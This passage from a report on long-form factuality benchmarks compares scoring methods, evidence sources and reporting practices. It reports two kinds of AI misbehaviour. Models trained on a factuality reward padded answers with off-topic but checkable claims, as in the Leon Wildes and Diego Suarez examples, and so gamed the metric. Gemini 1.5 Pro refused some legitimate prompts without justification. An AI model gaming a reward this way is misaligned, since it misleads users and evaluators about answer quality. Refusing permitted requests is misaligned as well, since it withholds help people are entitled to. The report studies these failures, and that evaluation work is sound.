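These scores of around 90% were measured differently from FActScore's 58%, so the gap does not show that biographies are far harder than everything else or that models improved enormously within a year. FActScore's 2023 study used human labels, a single Wikipedia article as evidence and a sample that deliberately included many obscure people. WildHallucinations used automatic labels, several web pages per subject and names that users had typed into a chatbot.

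The choice of prompts and scoring method can greatly change factuality scores, as results for GPT-3.5 models show. ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, scored 58% on biographies in the FActScore study. Two later versions scored 44% and 54% on VeriScore's biographies, and another scored 80% on people in WildHallucinations. The models differ somewhat, but not enough to explain most of this 36-point range on the same kind of subject.

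*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test because it applies several scoring methods to the same models and prompts. It selects 1,000 prompts from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, keeping those that had led models to produce many unsupported or undecidable statements, and sorts them into three tiers. The 532 prompts in the Hard tier had drawn such statements from the strongest models in the collection. The table shows precision on this tier, in percent. VERIFY is FactBench's own method, and Factcheck-GPT is an earlier one.

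| Scoring method | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 57.1 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| SAFE | 67.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| VERIFY | 75.7 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 87.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o's score varies by 30 points depending on the method, while the four models' scores differ by at most about 7 points under any one method. The methods give different scores partly because Factcheck-GPT relies on its own model's knowledge when it finds no evidence, whereas VERIFY labels such statements undecidable and gives no credit for them.

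The ranking of the models also changes with the method. VERIFY ranks the larger Llama model last, even though fewer of its statements were labeled unsupported. The model used more subjective words, such as "solid" and "well-known", which made more of its statements undecidable. Precision still falls from the Easy tier to the Hard tier under all four methods.

Refusals complicate this comparison too. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined nearly 10% of the Hard prompts, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged a quarter of its refusals unjustified. For example, it refused a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines as if it were a request for medical advice.

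### Harder prompts

By 2025, LongFact had become too easy to separate the best models. For *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder set of 10,156 prompts. A language model wrote questions from Wikipedia titles, and an automatic filter kept those on which Llama models had a VeriScore precision below 60%. Human annotators then edited or rejected any that were ambiguous or unanswerable, or whose answers were likely to change over time. A typical prompt asks about Benni McCarthy's difficulties in his first seasons as coach of Cape Town City FC and the team's results.

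Six leading models answered the prompts using 20 retrieved passages. Human annotators then used web search to check the claims in 100 sentences per model on each benchmark. Most models exceeded 90% precision on LongFact. Precision was about 85% on FactBench's Hard tier, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on a subset of 421 especially hard FACTORY prompts. Because the annotators used the same method throughout, the differences between these benchmarks are more reliable than comparisons across papers.

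The 60% figure is low because the researchers chose the hard subset by looking for prompts on which Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50%. It shows that questions about other subjects can be as difficult as biographies, but it is little evidence of how often such difficult questions come up.

Chen, Li and colleagues also found faults in the older prompt sets. One LongFact prompt is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. About 16% of FactBench's Hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" that invite opinions. A low score on prompts like these may be due more to flaws in the prompt than to the model.

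To test what makes its detailed prompts hard, FACTORY replaced a sample of them with general questions about each name mentioned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the general questions, but still lower than on older benchmarks. So the difficulty comes partly from obscure subjects and partly from the demand for specific details.

### VeriScore on newer models

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to score models' answers to six prompt sets. The models had no web search. Two of the sets, FAVA and AlpacaFact, are new to this report. FAVA contains questions that need information from several sources, and AlpacaFact contains fact-seeking instructions from real users. The table gives precision in percent.

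| Model | Biographies | LongFact | FAVA | AlpacaFact | FactBench Hard | FACTORY Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.8 | 65.3 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 50.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26.5 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 22.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 15.5 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 46.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 60.2 | 53.3 | 22.2 |
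| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for factuality | 47.1 | 79.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 54.8 |

Biographies are again much harder than every set except FACTORY Hard. Amatya and colleagues' figures for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B show a similar gap.

DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before answering, scored lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, V3 and Qwen 2.5, on all six sets. So although scores vary greatly between domains, the same one of two related models can score higher in every domain when the difference between them is large.

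FACTORY Hard scores here are far below the 60% in the original study, where the models had access to retrieved passages and humans checked the claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say leading models reach about 40% precision on FACTORY. That seems to be an error, since the FACTORY paper gives 40% as the share of claims that are *not* factual.

The last row shows a small model trained by reinforcement learning with VeriScore's precision as part of the reward. Training raised its average precision from 45% to 68% and the number of supported claims per answer by 23%. The largest gain was on FACTORY Hard, where the model far outscores DeepSeek V3. It probably learned to choose statements that a search will confirm, since about 7,000 training prompts are unlikely to have taught it that many obscure facts.

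Training a model to score well on a factuality metric can make its answers less relevant. In an early experiment, a model was rewarded for precision and the number of supported claims, without regard to relevance. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Its precision was 74.5%, higher than the final model's, but a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37% of the time. Rewarding relevance instead of the number of supported claims raised that to 54%. A high VeriScore outside biographies is therefore weak evidence of a good answer if the developer trained the model on the metric.

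### Frontier models

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports error rates on LongFact and FActScore prompts. As with the biography figures given earlier, o3, using web browsing, marked each claim in the answers as true, false or unsure. The figures below come from two OpenAI charts, one for models without browsing and one for models with it.

| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
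|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Without browsing, both models made about three to four times as many errors on biographies as on questions about concepts, but browsing nearly eliminated the difference. This is good evidence that biographies are hard mainly because they require recalling obscure facts, and that strong models can now make up for this by searching. The earlier search-equipped models in WildHallucinations were much worse at using what they found.

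Models appeared to make more errors in real conversations than on either benchmark. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's contained an error. OpenAI used a different grading setup for this test and counted minor errors, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a 1% error rate on biographies is not a safe estimate for everyday use, even with browsing on.

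These results don't describe the newest models. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report no LongFact or FActScore results. They instead report error rates on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use, so they can show progress between models but can't replace the older figures.

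## How far a score can be trusted

Most of the claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported haven't been shown to be false. Of the 320 claims that annotators labeled for Song and colleagues, 55% were supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Three people agreed completely on 82% of the 50 claims they all labeled, so careless labeling doesn't explain the large inconclusive share. Nearly all the inconclusive claims had some part that the search results didn't address.

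### Why true claims go unsupported

Claims about causes are especially hard to confirm. One book continuation credited George Marshall's leadership with ensuring that a military maneuver in the Philippines went flawlessly. A search snippet might confirm that Marshall took part, but VeriScore counts the claim as supported only if a snippet attributes the success to his leadership. A historian could infer this from many documents, but a few search snippets are unlikely to establish it.

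Another claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era. The claims that VeriScore accepts tend to sound more like encyclopedia entries. For example, a snippet giving the year 1962 was enough to support a claim that Indigenous women in Australia gained full voting rights late. A model that explains why things happened can therefore score lower than an equally accurate one that lists dates.

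Opening the full web pages may not resolve many inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues did this for 15 such claims and could confirm only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one of them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that evaluators should report inconclusive claims separately and not expect better retrieval to eliminate them.

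WildHallucinations stores full pages, but its pipeline still marks some true facts as unsupported. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues reviewed every fact marked unsupported in three models' answers about 50 names. They found that 19% of these facts for GPT-4o, 26% for Claude 3 Haiku and 27% for Llama 3 70B were not real errors. The pipeline had either retrieved the wrong passages or misjudged the right ones.

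Zhao, Goyal and colleagues conclude that these errors affect the models about equally. The error rates are roughly similar, but correcting the errors raises the score more for a model with more facts marked unsupported. Applying these rates to the overall scores would raise GPT-4o from 92.3% to about 93.8% and Llama from 87.0% to about 90.5%, narrowing the gap from 5.3 points to 3.3. This is a rough estimate because the review did not look for false facts that the pipeline had accepted.

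### Checking VeriScore's verdicts

Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to score Llama 3.1 8B and five versions of it, each retrained with a different method for improving factuality. To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims against the search results without seeing VeriScore's labels. The two gave the same label to 203 claims. Among these, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

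Mistaken rejections matter most when precision is low. The untrained model's biographies had a precision of 35%. If the audit's error rates applied to all the model's claims, the corrected figure would be about 57%. The rates probably don't apply exactly, because the sample contained equal numbers of claims labeled relevant and irrelevant, and the rates leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed. Still, the calculation shows that VeriScore could considerably underestimate precision.

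VeriFastScore's mistakes went mostly the other way, accepting claims it should have rejected. Poor extraction can also make an answer look too accurate. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that gold could lose 20–50% of its price if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE's extractor dropped the condition, leaving an unqualified prediction. When annotators restored the missing context to incomplete claims like this one, about a quarter of the verdicts changed. The number of supported claims fell sharply, and more claims were contradicted.

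An evaluator should check samples of both accepted and rejected claims, ideally for every model in the comparison, because a single agreement rate can hide a large difference between the two groups.

Errors on individual claims can partly cancel out in the score for a whole answer. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) tested this against human labels on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. VeriScore's precision had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 with the human scores, depending on the underlying model, and differed from them by about 9 percentage points per biography on average. That is accurate enough to separate good biographies from bad ones, but not to rank two that are a few points apart.

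TriQua, the paper's own method, did slightly better, with an average error of about 8 points. It separates a claim's core from its details and scores each part. If an answer gives France's population in a certain year, excluding its overseas departments, and only the year is wrong, VeriScore rejects the whole claim, while TriQua counts two of the three parts as correct. The experiment covered only biographies, and it did not test the original VeriScore setup because it used Wikipedia as evidence and newer open models as verifiers.

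### The evidence source

When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web evidence, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full-length answers. The untrained model dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%. Two of the retrained models scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, one by a statistically significant margin. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had web support, so the drop came mostly from claims for which the checker found support only outside the article.

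This affects how to read FActScore's original figures, but it does not correct them. Min and colleagues deliberately measured support from a source that users trust, so their 58% for ChatGPT is a weaker guide to how many of its facts were true. Of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, they classed seven as errors that could be found only by reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. One was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities.

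Web evidence would probably have raised ChatGPT's score, but we can't infer by how much from this experiment, so it would be wrong to add 20 points to the 2023 scores. Amatya and colleagues studied a different model, and their automatic search looked through the article in 25-word passages, so it could miss support that a human reader would find. VeriScore's longer claims also need more evidence than atomic facts do.

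Anyone comparing models should choose one evidence source in advance and use it for all of them. If they also save the retrieved text, they can later tell whether a score changed because the model changed or because the web did.

### The choice of K and the length of answers

Because K is the median claim count across the tested models, adding or removing a model can change everyone's F1@K. Amatya and colleagues calculated the untrained model's score on the same biographies with K taken from different groups of models:

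| Models used to set K | K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five variants that give very short answers | 5 | 0.442 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 |

For example, an answer with 28 claims, 12 of them supported, has full recall and an F1@K of 0.60 at K = 5. At K = 29, its recall is only 12/29 and its F1@K drops to 0.42.

The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every K in this test. Small differences were less stable. After irrelevant claims were removed, one retrained model's gain over the untrained model was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. It is safer to fix K before scoring and to report precision and claim counts alongside F1@K.

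Even with a fixed K, F1@K can be higher for unnecessarily long answers. On FreshQA's short factual questions, where K is 4, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 5.5 claims per answer and GPT-4o averaged 3.4. Haiku got an F1@K of 77.9 and GPT-4o got 58.2, mainly because Haiku's recall was 89% and GPT-4o's was 55%. Song and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o tended to answer the question directly, while Haiku added background information.

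Which model was more precise depends on how precision is calculated. When Song and colleagues pooled all the claims, GPT-4o had the higher share of supported claims (74.7% against Haiku's 72.7%), but Haiku had the higher average precision per answer (75.3% against 67.9%). Pooling gives more weight to answers with more claims, while averaging weights every answer equally, so a report should say which method it uses. F1@K is a poor choice for questions that a sentence can answer.

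A factuality metric also needs a rule for scoring answers that contain no claims. FAITH, one of the five training methods, produced a model that often gave one-word replies. On general fact-seeking instructions, the model's precision was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues excluded them. Both figures are hard to interpret without the share of answers that contained any claims.

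### Off-topic and repeated claims

VeriScore has no filter for irrelevant or repeated claims, so one biography got credit twice for saying that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim's relevance, then gave no credit for irrelevant ones. For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions.

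Those drops are upper bounds because the filter makes mistakes. Human auditors agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Evaluators should therefore report precision both with and without the filter. The unfiltered score better measures how often a model's statements are supported, while the filtered score better reflects what a user would want from an answer.

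As the Leon Wildes answer showed, training a model on such a score can reward off-topic claims. Amatya and colleagues saw the same problem when they reproduced the reinforcement-learning method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The main part of its reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number supported. When the prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about that person. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous ones.

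This part of the reward came to 0.93, the same as an answer with 13 claims, all supported, would get. An admission of ignorance contains no claims and would get zero, so padding scores higher than an honest refusal. The relevance part of the reward can add at most 0.1, which is too little to change this. The Suarez answer came from a run without the relevance part, but in a second run that included it, the reward still rose with the number of off-topic claims.

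In the shared test, none of the five methods substantially improved factuality over the untrained model. The reproduction used only about a tenth of the original training steps, so this result doesn't refute the large gains that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported. It is still a reason to test a trained model with a metric other than the one used in its reward.

### Differences between runs

Repeated runs often extract different claims from the same answer, so a score can vary by as much as the improvement a researcher hopes to measure. In one test with SAFE, Amatya and colleagues scored the same model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points. The 95% interval around that difference reached 5 points, so their first estimate of a 2.7-point gain from training could have been noise.

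They then scored both models on 190 prompts in a single session and compared the answers prompt by prompt. The gain was again 2.7 points, but the interval now ran from 1.3 to 4.2, which is much better evidence of a real improvement. Comparing models this way reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, so scoring at least some answers twice is also worthwhile.

The prompts need to stay the same for scores to be comparable. A version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 shifted an unchanged model's absolute scores by about 19 points, far more than most differences between models in a results table.

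### Facts that an answer leaves out

F1@K counts supported claims without checking whether the question calls for them, so an answer can have full recall and still omit the main point. To address this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts with reference facts. In FactRBench, recall is the share of those facts that an answer contains.

The reference facts for 649 prompts from FactBench are the supported facts from four leading models' answers. For another 447 questions, they come from popular Reddit answers. One question, written before an executive order made English the official language of the United States in March 2025, asks why the country had not made it official. Llama 3.1 70B replied only that the country had no official language at the federal level. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 34% because it gave none of the reasons.

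Recall on FactRBench depends heavily on where the reference facts come from. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the FactBench prompts and 17% on the Reddit questions. The 77% may be too high because some of the reference facts came from GPT-4o's own answers. The 17% is hard to interpret because the references combine several people's answers, and a good reply need not include everything they mention. These scores are more useful for comparing models that did not contribute reference facts than for judging how complete an answer is.

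The GAMUT benchmark, from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), goes further by specifying what a complete answer needs. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. Each question has about 15 checks, which a language model drafted and human experts revised. A check can require one particular fact, the correct order of steps, or at least two items from a list of acceptable examples, so that answers aren't penalized for choosing different but equally good ones.

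The checks fall into three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Within each level, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + O + 2C}$$

where $M$ is the number of checks the answer meets, $P$ the number it partly meets, $O$ the number it omits and $C$ the number it contradicts. With six checks met, one partly met, two omitted and one contradicted, the score is 4.5/11, or 0.41. If the answer had left out the false statement, it would have scored 0.65.

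The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It omitted 29% of the required content and contradicted only 4%, so a precision score would not reflect most of its shortcomings. It scored 73.7% on a text-only version that named the subject of each photograph, so some of the original difficulty came from recognizing what was in the picture.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks, which may have helped its score. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues found nearly the same scores with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, but that doesn't test whether the drafting gave Gemini an advantage. GAMUT also doesn't penalize false statements that none of its checks cover, so it works best alongside a precision metric.

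### What to report

Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing relevance-aware scores with claim counts and abstention rates. A reader also needs several other details to judge a score:

- the prompts, the models that extracted and verified the claims, and the date of the run
- the evidence source, with the retrieved text if possible
- precision and the average numbers of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims per answer
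- the value of K, how the evaluator chose it, and the scores at one or two other values
- the treatment of abstentions, answers without claims, repeated claims and irrelevant claims
- the variation between repeated runs, and confidence intervals for the differences between models
- the results of a human check of both accepted and rejected claims
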